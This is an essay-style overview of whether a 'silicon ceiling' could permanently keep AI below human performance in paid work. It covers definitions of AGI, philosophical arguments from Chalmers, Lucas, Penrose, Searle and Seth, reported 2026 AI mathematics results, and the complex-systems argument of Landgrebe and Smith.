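# Whether a silicon ceiling could keep AI below human level in paid work

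## What a silicon ceiling would be

A silicon ceiling is a hypothetical limit that would keep computer-based artificial intelligence (AI) below human level on at least some tasks that people are paid to do, however long development continued. People would keep those tasks because nothing else could do them as well. Without such a limit, the division of labour between people and AI would depend on price, law and what customers want.

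Three separate questions tend to travel under the one name. Could any machine ever do the work? Will the methods that AI companies use now get there? Would people keep some of the work even if machines could do it? The answers can come apart. Someone who expects today's neural networks to stall may still expect a later kind of machine to succeed, and someone who thinks machines could do everything may still expect patients to ask for a human nurse. (The phrase also has an unrelated use: BCG's *AI at Work*, a yearly survey by a consulting firm, applied it to frontline employees' lag in taking up AI tools, and BCG (2026) declared that ceiling gone once 74% of them used AI regularly.)

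### A level that AI never passes

For a paid task such as drawing blood, let *h* be the level at which people do it, and let *a(t)* be the level of the best AI system in existence at time *t*. A silicon ceiling on that task is a level *c*, lower than *h*, such that *a(t)* ≤ *c* at every future time. Such a ceiling is hard to establish mainly because the inequality must hold at every future time.

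Even very slow progress does not amount to a silicon ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical analysis of AI systems that help to build their successors, distinguishes a limit on speed from a limit on height. If the limit is on how much capability can rise each year, growth eventually becomes linear, and capability will in time pass any given level. Under a ceiling, capability approaches a horizontal asymptote but never passes it. The textbook case is logistic growth, in which capability *A* changes at the rate *kA* − *kA*²/*K*. While *A* is small, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. As *A* nears *K*, the two terms cancel and growth stops. A silicon ceiling is the case where *K* lies below *h*. The equation does not require this, and Ord allows for a plateau many orders of magnitude above the starting level.

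Shrinking gains do not show that there is a ceiling either. If each generation of AI adds half of what the last one added, the total never passes twice the first gain. If instead the second generation adds half of the first gain, the third adds a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total has no upper bound, though it takes 12,367 generations to pass ten times the first gain. In both cases, progress would seem to be running out over the first few generations.

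A temporary plateau is not a silicon ceiling, because systems that stopped improving for thirty years could start again when somebody found a better method. A limit above human level is not a silicon ceiling either. A chess program that reached perfect play could not improve further, but it would still be far better than any grandmaster.

The human level also needs a precise definition, because people keep getting better tools, including AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives an extreme example in which people could match a superintelligent machine at any task by building one and giving it the task. The report avoids this problem by fixing a date for the comparison. It defines human-level AI by the performance of today's median individual, and it compares superintelligence with large groups of experts who have the technology of 2010.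 Without a fixed date, *h* would rise with every AI system that people got to use, and AI could stay "below human level" only because the human level included help from AI.

### Which worker, which tasks, at what price

Some AI companies use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean roughly AI that matches people across economically valuable work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter doesn't specify which humans, at what price, whether plumbing counts, or whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. OpenAI has also used other wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* has "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission without defining AGI.

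The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI specialists and practised forecasters, uses a much more demanding version. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. A footnote on the same page shortens this to beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher human standard and omits the cost limit.

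AGI could arrive under either definition even if a silicon ceiling exists. An AI system could meet the Charter's definition and still be permanently worse than people at whatever work falls outside "most". It could meet the institute's standard and permanently fail at one in ten non-physical tasks in every office job, and at every physical task. A system could also miss the institute's standard because it costs six times as much as a person, which would not show that it had hit a ceiling on ability.

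Other definitions make these choices differently. Genewein and colleagues require median human performance on most cognitive tasks and leave out robotics. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires AI to be as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, though a reader of its blog objected that it had not defined "virtually". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus, which includes robotics, is both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags, so AI could take over remote work before it meets the definition. But a system could also fail at most remote jobs and still meet the definition, which doesn't cover long projects or new scientific ideas.

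To see how much hangs on these choices, imagine a ward nurse whose job splits into eight tasks, and an AI system, with a robot attached, that performs like this:

| Task | Physical? | Beats the median nurse? | Beats a 90th-percentile nurse? | Cost, as a multiple of the nurse's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up notes | no | yes | yes | 0.1 |
| Checking doses against the drug chart | no | yes | yes | 0.1 |
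| Briefing the next shift | no | yes | no | 0.1 |
| Answering relatives by phone | no | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Judging from monitors who is getting worse | no | yes | yes | 8 |
| Drawing blood | yes | yes | no | 20 |
| Washing and turning a frail patient | yes | no | no | 30 |
| Calming a confused patient at the bedside | yes | no | no | 30 |

If cost is ignored, the system outperforms the median nurse on six of eight tasks, so it can do "most" of the job but not all of it. If it may cost no more than the nurse, the count drops to four of eight, which is not most. With the physical tasks excluded and no cost limit, it outperforms the median nurse on all five remaining tasks. It outperforms the 90th-percentile nurse on three of those five, or two under the institute's cost limit. Two of five is 40%, and the institute's threshold is 90%. The institute's definition would probably not cover this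 job at all, since few people would call nursing mainly non-physical. AI could therefore meet the institute's standard for AGI without taking over any bedside care.

All of that describes a single moment, and a ceiling would mean that some "no" in the table stays "no" permanently. (If the confused patient settles only because a human is there, the nurse keeps that task for a reason other than ability.) The choice of worker still matters, because a higher standard makes it easier for a limit on AI to count as a ceiling. A system stuck permanently between the median nurse and the best one would be under a ceiling if the standard were the best nurse, but not if it were the median nurse. "AI will never equal the best nurse" is therefore a much weaker claim than "AI will never equal an ordinary nurse", and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

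Public arguments about AGI often use criteria that include no paid tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested Astra on its puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the model scored 99.9% with software specific to its maker and 62.7% in a neutral set-up. The foundation replied that saturating its test, or scoring so near the maximum that the test can no longer separate the best systems, does not prove AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026), the research firm Forrester called Astra an early form of competent AGI, judging it on learning, collaboration and tool-building, while the AGI Society thought the published evidence too thin to support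 any such claim. Resolving this disagreement would help little in predicting whether a machine will ever do a paid task such as washing a patient as well as a nurse does.

### Four kinds of limit

Four kinds of limit could hold AI back permanently. A limit in principle would apply to any computer, whatever its size, program or cost. A hardware limit comes from how much computing power the available chips, energy and money can provide. A method limit applies to one way of building AI, such as training large neural networks, but might not apply to another. A task limit comes from the task itself, so neither people nor machines can overcome it. For example, neither a nurse nor a machine can say exactly how many patients will arrive on a given night next winter.

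Some of these limits threaten human-level AI more than others. A task limit cannot by itself keep AI below human level, because it limits people too. A method limit produces a silicon ceiling only if every other workable method also has a limit below human level. A hardware limit does so only if no future supply of chips and energy would be enough for human-level AI. A limit in principle would be decisive if it applied to computers but somehow not to people.

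That proviso matters when reading lists of what AI can never do. Genewein and colleagues give six fundamental limitations of superintelligence: the laws of physics, the real-time pace of experiments, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, computational complexity and logic. The first four limit a hospital's staff as much as its computers. Complexity theory deals with intractable problems, which are solvable in principle but need resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. Logical limits include the halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Some critics of AI hold that people escape these last two kinds of limit. Genewein and colleagues make no such exception, and they add that complexity bounds often describe the worst case, while approximate solutions do well in practice. They also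 concede that the list does little to help predict whether any particular capability is possible.

Ord gives a different list, of ceilings at which self-improving AI might level off. The highest, intelligence itself, involves task limits, because even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favoured the other side, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. The next is intelligence per unit of resource, a hardware limit that Ord illustrates with the solar system's having one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion. This ceiling is too high to have much bearing on paid work. The hardware paradigm is a more relevant limit, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The algorithmic paradigm is the corresponding method limit, since the best possible neural network may fall far short of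 the best use of the same computing power.

Training data, also on Ord's list, is another method limit, and a silicon ceiling on paid work would most plausibly take this form. Existing data lacks much of what people know but can't put into words, and much of the context around what they do write down. A system could be very intelligent overall and still have no way to learn certain skills. Ord's remaining entry, "earlier limits", covers an ascent that stalls because of a flaw in the AI that began it. This fits none of the four kinds exactly but is closest to a method limit, and it is only a temporary plateau if people can start again from a different system.

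Ord does not place any of these ceilings below human level. Some of them, such as the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data, would constrain machines but not people. Those limits belong to particular ways of building AI, though, and another way might avoid them. He asks where AI progress would end, and several of the ceilings could be far above human level.

Genewein and colleagues also list seven bottlenecks, and they think nobody can yet tell which would stop progress for years and which would only slow it. Four are candidate method limits: a shortage of data, neural networks that may prove inadequate, trouble forming new concepts, and the lack of good ways to evaluate superhuman work. Runaway demand for money and natural resources would be a hardware limit. Research that gets harder as a field matures would mean slow progress, and a deliberate slowdown by governments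 would be a choice rather than a limit on ability. On balance, they think AI collectives are unlikely to plateau at or near human level, because software, unlike a brain, gains speed, memory and exact copies of itself as computers improve. The focus on collectives matters for claims about single tasks, because if one robot cannot find a vein, ten thousand will do no better unless they learn from their failures and share the lessons, which Genewein and colleagues also count as an advantage.

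### What would settle it

A partial ceiling would exist if there were at least one paid task that AI could never do as well as people. A total ceiling, with AI below people at every paid task, is already ruled out, because machines outperform people at the calculations that workers called "computers" were once paid to do.

Failure alone cannot establish even a partial ceiling. If a robot cannot turn a frail patient in 2026, or even in 2046, that is evidence only about what robots can do in that year. Showing that AI could never do a task requires a reason, from logic, physics or the task itself, why no later system could do it. Ruling out a ceiling on a task requires only one system that matches the human level at a fixed date, regardless of how AI performs on other tasks.

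But successes on individual tasks do not refute the whole claim. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Ord argues that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's set, but might still be unable to keep learning on the job, learn from few examples or create anything new. Someone can always point to a task that AI has not yet mastered. Only a general argument can cover tasks that no machine has attempted, and the best-known one starts from the fact that the human brain, a physical object, already does them.

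## The human brain as evidence against a ceiling

Set out in steps, the argument from the brain runs as follows:

1. Human brains do all the work that employers pay people to do.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. A computer can calculate what a physical system does closely enough to match its performance.
4. So a computer could do all that work as well as people do.

The argument from the human brain is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. Birds, for example, showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. If the argument holds, there is no limit in principle, and any silicon ceiling must come from cost, the methods people use, or their failure to find a design that works.

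### Chalmers's two versions

The philosopher David Chalmers gives two careful versions of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). The first is about emulating a brain, which means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Its first premise is that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way, as a heart or a liver is. The other premises are that people will be able to emulate this machine within centuries, and that an emulation would be AI, which Chalmers defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless a "defeater", such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops people from using a capacity they have.

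An approximate emulation of a nurse's brain only has to nurse as well as she does. It couldn't predict what she will say next Tuesday, because tiny rounding errors would grow and it would soon drift away from the original. But the nurse herself would also say something different on Tuesday if she slept badly on Monday. It also matters little that Chalmers sets the bar at an average human, because if an ordinary nurse's brain can be a model for a machine, so can the best nurse's.

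Chalmers's other version of the argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so an opponent would have to claim that evolution had supernatural help, relied on a process that nobody can reproduce, or succeeded only through extraordinary luck.

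The serious objection to arguing from evolution is that it may have produced human intelligence by luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a billion billion, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on such a planet, so our own evolution shows only that the odds are above zero. Animals as distantly related as octopuses and monkeys evolved problem-solving separately, which suggests that some of the early steps were not flukes, but as far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence evolved here only once. Evolution is therefore good evidence that intelligence is possible, but much weaker evidence that it is easy to make. The emulation argument avoids this problem because there are now eight billion human brains to copy, however lucky evolution was.

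### Bodies, souls and physics

Some paid work requires a body as well as a brain. A nurse, for example, needs hands to wash a patient. Hands are physical systems too, so the argument extends to them, but for physical jobs it shows only that a computer could control a body as well as a brain does, if somebody builds a good enough body. A working adult's brain has also had decades of upbringing and training, so an emulation of a newborn's brain would still have to be trained before it could do a job such as nursing.

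Chalmers thinks opponents have most reason to attack the claim that brains are physical systems. To do so, they need a non-physical process that changes what neurons do and that nobody could emulate or create artificially. He sees little evidence for such a process, though he does not regard the matter as settled. He has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is something over and above neurons, but that view alone does not give opponents the process they need.

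As far as anyone has shown, a computer with enough time and memory can calculate the effects of the laws that govern brain chemistry to any accuracy. It has to round the brain's continuously varying quantities to a limited number of digits, but the rounding errors can be made far smaller than the noise in warm neurons. Differences that small can hardly be what makes someone a good accountant. Random quantum events don't rule out simulating a brain either, because a program can draw random numbers.

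Some writers rest the point on the Church–Turing thesis instead. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) describes it as the claim that a person with unlimited resources can compute a function over the natural numbers if and only if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. He infers that human intelligence is equivalent to a universal computer, but notes that scholars still debate whether the thesis can be proved. Even if the thesis is true, it covers only a person working through a calculation. The argument from the brain needs a stronger claim that covers everything neurons do, including whatever happens when a nurse senses that something is wrong.

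The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected in 1972 that human skill does not consist of following explicit rules. Chalmers replies that a brain can be mechanical without following explicit rules, and that an artificial system could work the same way. Neural networks are the obvious example, because they adjust millions of connection strengths instead of applying rules that a programmer wrote.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

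A more ambitious objection uses a theorem about formal systems to try to prove that minds do something no computer can. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, explicit enough that a computer can check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic fails to prove at least one true statement of arithmetic.

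Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For a given system *F*, he could then construct an arithmetical sentence *G* that is true exactly when *F* contains no proof of *G*. If *F* did prove *G*, it could also prove by arithmetic that this proof exists, and therefore that *G* is false. *F* would then be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it contains no proof of *G*, which means *G* is true.

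The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), turned this into an argument about people:

1. Suppose that some computer could prove everything a human mathematician can. The statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system *F*.
2. *F* is consistent, because the mathematician is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, *F* does not prove its sentence *G*.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
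5. So the mathematician can prove something that the computer cannot, contrary to the supposition.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further, most fully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum effects inside neurons.

Most critics think the argument goes wrong where the mathematician "sees" that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and the computer can prove that too. To do better than the computer, the mathematician must know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to be a complete description of her own mathematical reasoning. It would be enormous, and she would have no way to be sure that it contains no contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

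Mathematicians have been wrong about whether their axioms are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought self-evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. If human reasoning as a whole contains a flaw like Frege's, it is not consistent and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. If it contains no such flaw, a second theorem of Gödel's is relevant: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A mathematician who was a consistent machine therefore could not prove that the system describing her is consistent, and human mathematicians seem to be in that position.

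Penrose tried to avoid this by supposing that mathematicians simply know that their own reasoning is sound. Chalmers answered in a separate 1995 paper that this supposition alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mind is a computer.

Alan Turing had dealt with the basic worry in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that the theorem does show that any particular machine has limits, but that people assert without proof that the human intellect has none. People also give wrong answers often enough that they shouldn't feel very superior when a machine does. And someone who answers a question that one machine can't has outdone only that machine, not all machines at once. Adding *G* to the axioms of *F* gives a new system that proves *G* in one line. The new system has an unprovable sentence of its own, but another machine can prove that one.

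Even if Penrose is right, Chalmers points out that engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum process. That device would not be an ordinary computer, so there would still be a limit in principle for silicon, but not for machines in general. Penrose's argument from Gödel sentences would also be far from establishing a limit in paid work, since hardly anyone is paid to judge whether formal systems are consistent. To extend it that far, Penrose has to assume that ordinary understanding depends on the same non-computable insight. If it does, computers should be conspicuously bad at original mathematics.

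### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not made public. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can pay for.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the 372 with some claimed success were roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying a great many cases. Most of the results needed a general argument.

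About 42% of the release's main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. If the checker is sound, a successful check rules out gaps in the logic, but it does not show that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that match for the release as a whole. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day over a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published at the end of November, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to turn out correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half of the main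 results that have no Lean proof.

The best-checked of the famous results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of interest have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. The Lean version states the theorem in nine lines using a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for the formal statement to differ from the intended theorem. Leech and colleagues link to an outside replication of the check.

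A stronger theorem soon overtook it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran the 17 million lines of code through several independent proof checkers. If every zero of interest has real part 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8, so the certificate also confirms the weaker result about the zeta function. (OpenAI's paper makes the same claim for a wider family of functions, which the certificate does not cover.)

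Other headline claims are in a less settled state:

- **A case of the Hodge conjecture.** The number theorist Dongryul Kim has found the result useful in his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. But the proof had not passed review by late November, and Kim was not sure that anyone understood it.
- **Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions.** The question is whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two further new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.
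- **The existence of Yang–Mills theory.** OpenAI announced this proof on 26 October, separately from the manuscripts. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

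The written proofs and the Lean code are best considered separately because they can differ. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A Cambridge team under Anders Hansen later found that the Lean code did not match the paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper.

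None of this refutes Lucas's argument on its own terms. Any theorem that Lean accepts is a theorem of a formal system, so these proofs cannot show that a machine has stepped outside all such systems. But nearly everything human mathematicians publish also fits within a single formal system, the usual axioms of set theory.

The proofs are strong evidence against the prediction that computers would be bad at original mathematics. People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. If human mathematicians have a non-computable kind of insight, the machine's part in finding that proof did not require much of it. Alpöge chose the approach, but by his own account Claude then went beyond the mathematics he had mastered. The number theorist Ana Caraiani, whom 72news.ru also cites, considers the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.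 Her point is fair, but human proofs rest on those structures too.

The October papers were poorly explained. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the texts were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the later proof but noted that no human yet fully understands it. Universities pay mathematicians to explain and teach as well as to prove theorems, so poor explanation is a shortfall on a paid task. Bad writing in one release is weak evidence that the shortfall will last. The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model reported no result would be more informative, since a pattern in the failures might point to something the method cannot do. Sutherland has asked OpenAI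 to publish them.

### Understanding, experience and what an employer pays for

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back other shapes, which read to the people outside like a native speaker's answers, though he understands none of it. Searle argues that a computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by their shape, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

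Many philosophers answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

Even if Searle's Chinese room argument is right, it isn't evidence that AI will perform worse than people in paid work, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A company could use the room to answer letters from Chinese customers, though it might be slow. The same reasoning applies to a machine the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks it up. Chalmers sets both cases aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, because systems that behave superintelligently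 would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

A related objection, which does concern performance, is that a system without understanding may break down in unfamiliar situations. For example, it might write faultless notes for a thousand patients, then fail to notice that it has been given the wrong patient's chart. That could well be true of particular systems. But it is a prediction about error rates, which tests can confirm or refute, and the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't support it, because the room never makes a mistake.

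The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive, most fully in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Brains regulate bodies that must constantly maintain themselves, and Seth thinks experience arises from this regulation and not from computation alone. He also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so a machine could have much of one and none of the other. His main thesis therefore doesn't imply a ceiling on what AI can do at work.

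One part of Seth's case does bear on performance. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on different machines. Seth doubts that brains have this separation, because what a neuron does is closely tied to its chemistry and metabolism. If he is right, an emulation that copied only the wiring might leave out something that matters for skill. Including more of the biology would take more computing power, but that is not a limit in principle. AI also need not copy the brain at all, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

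Searle liked to point out that nobody expects a simulated storm to leave them wet. This matters only for work whose product a simulation can't supply, such as water for a field. A simulated accountant can still produce a real tax return. Some customers may want the worker to have real experiences, as with a therapist who feels sympathy, but that is a preference about who does the work, and it could keep people employed even if AI faced no ceiling.

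### Possible does not mean affordable or findable

The argument from the brain doesn't limit how much computing power or energy silicon might need to reach human level. The surest way to emulate a brain would be to simulate every molecule, but no foreseeable computer could do that. Simulating it at the level of neurons would take far less computing power, but might not be enough. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differ by many orders of magnitude. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level performance is evidently possible at low power, though not necessarily in silicon.

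An existence proof also doesn't show how to build the thing it proves possible. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone flew. In 2010 Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He also acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that each new method had brought optimistic predictions followed by disappointment.

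A sceptic can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect a silicon ceiling, because the right program might exist but be intractable to find. Evolution found a solution, but it took a vast number of generations and possibly a great deal of luck. The argument also doesn't show whether any particular method, such as training a neural network on text, can do what brains do.

### Whether human level is a stopping point

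The argument so far supports only human-level machines, and emulation alone would take them no further. Chalmers notes that once an emulation is accurate, a better emulation is not a more intelligent one. He expects AI to pass the human level through other methods that are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. Learning algorithms are his leading example. An opponent could reply that humans are already as intelligent as any system can be, or that they are at a local peak with no easy path upwards. People's ability to create intelligence might also stop at exactly their own level. Chalmers finds these ideas possible but not very plausible, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the level human brains happened to reach.

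Google DeepMind has built a similar view into its safety planning, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call the "no human ceiling" assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They claim that nothing fundamental in the current way of building AI, broadly interpreted, limits systems to human-level capabilities. They add that merely automating what people can do now, and running it at much greater scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. They also claim that AI can work directly with kinds of data that people have no natural feel for. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which they say has a far better intuitive grasp of proteins than any person.

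Researchers see no obstacle, but this is weak evidence that none exists. AlphaFold is strong evidence, but only about proteins. The claim about scale and speed depends on AI first reaching the human level, which is what is in dispute. The plan doesn't have to rely heavily on the assumption, though. It includes the assumption because people may be unable to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and a safety plan should allow for this even if it is only a serious possibility.

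Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, doubt that AI collectives will plateau near human level, but they think the present approach could reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, disputes the idea that there must be a lot of room above human intelligence. Physics constrains any thinking machine, since nothing travels faster than light and some events are unpredictable. Complex systems can also have their own limits. For instance, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and the pattern suggests that a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit, and Walsh sees no reason to think either that humans are close to it or that it lies far beyond them.

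Walsh is just as sceptical about speed and self-improvement. He argues that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Chalmers expects people to improve a learning algorithm soon after it reaches human level. Walsh replies that such improvements have not been quick or easy, and that learning algorithms often stop getting better at a task however much people tune them.

Yampolskiy, replying to Walsh, agrees that there are limits but suggests they may be too remote to matter in practice. He also doubts Walsh's claim that a dog would not become more intelligent just by thinking faster. Nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and he regards the claim as speculation until someone runs the experiment on an accurate digital dog.

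Neither of them offers a way to measure how far away the limits are, and Walsh's agnosticism on that question seems right. But it gives little support to the idea of a silicon ceiling. A limit on intelligence as such cannot be lower than the level the best human workers have already reached, so it would not stop machines from matching them. Walsh himself predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, and his doubts were about runaway growth.

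## Proofs that human-level AI cannot be built or learned

Even if a program could nurse as well as a person, engineers might never be able to write or train it. Two arguments are meant to prove that they can't. Both rest on the premise that the brain is a physical system, and neither relies on Penrose's unknown physics. One is based on the mathematics of complex systems, and the other on a theorem about how hard it is to learn from examples.

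### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). It has three premises:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
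3. Computers can only run mathematical models, so engineers can build only what somebody can model.

They conclude that AGI is impossible, not just a long way off.

A hospital ward is complex in the sense meant here. Its staff and patients react to one another, and the same remark can mean different things at two bedsides. People and supplies flow through it, so it never settles into equilibrium. Even the range of things that can happen there changes, as it did when a new virus arrived in 2020. A computer chip, by contrast, is complicated rather than complex, because explicit rules describe what its billions of parts do.

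Such systems are also "non-ergodic", and most of the argument depends on this property. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her original money, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected holding after 100 rounds is about £13,000 because a tiny number of players win enormous sums, while the typical player has 52p.

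AI training also relies on averages. Engineers adjust a neural network until its average error on a set of examples is small. That average reliably predicts future errors only if new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance afterwards.

The coin game is weak support for this step, because anyone can model it exactly. Its odds never change, and a few lines of code can calculate how every player is likely to fare. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. But since the game is non-ergodic and can still be modelled, non-ergodicity alone can't be what puts a system beyond modelling. Learners have trouble when the odds change, which is a different property. Even then, a learner may succeed without a guarantee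 of success, just as a nurse who moves to a new hospital may.

They also answer the argument from the brain. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their exact starting state, which nobody could measure. They accept that a computer could run the simulation if someone supplied all this. They claim a limit on what people can find out, not on what computers can do in principle, and they say this limit would defeat every method of building AI. But an approximate emulation, like the one Chalmers describes, would need far less detail. They add that even a perfect copy of one brain could not predict the open-ended world around it, but human workers such as nurses can't predict it either.

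### How good a model has to be

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) is a reply to the book's first edition. Rapaport, a computer scientist, thinks the book treats "adequate" as if it meant "perfect". For example, its standard for self-driving cars is mathematically proven reliability. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. People also have to act on partial models of the world, because a complete model would be too much for anyone to use. An AI system therefore only needs to perform within the human range.

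Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot". One is that mathematicians don't yet know how to model complex systems, and the other is that no method for doing so could ever exist. The book's argument depends on the second, but its description of complex systems as unsuited to "any known type of mathematical model" supports only the first. To rule out future methods, it cites the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Even great physicists may be unable to foresee new mathematics, just as nobody before Newton could have said much about the prospects for calculus. Rapaport finds nothing in the book comparable to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. He also quotes a textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, which Landgrebe and Smith rely on, that describes complex systems as algorithmic.

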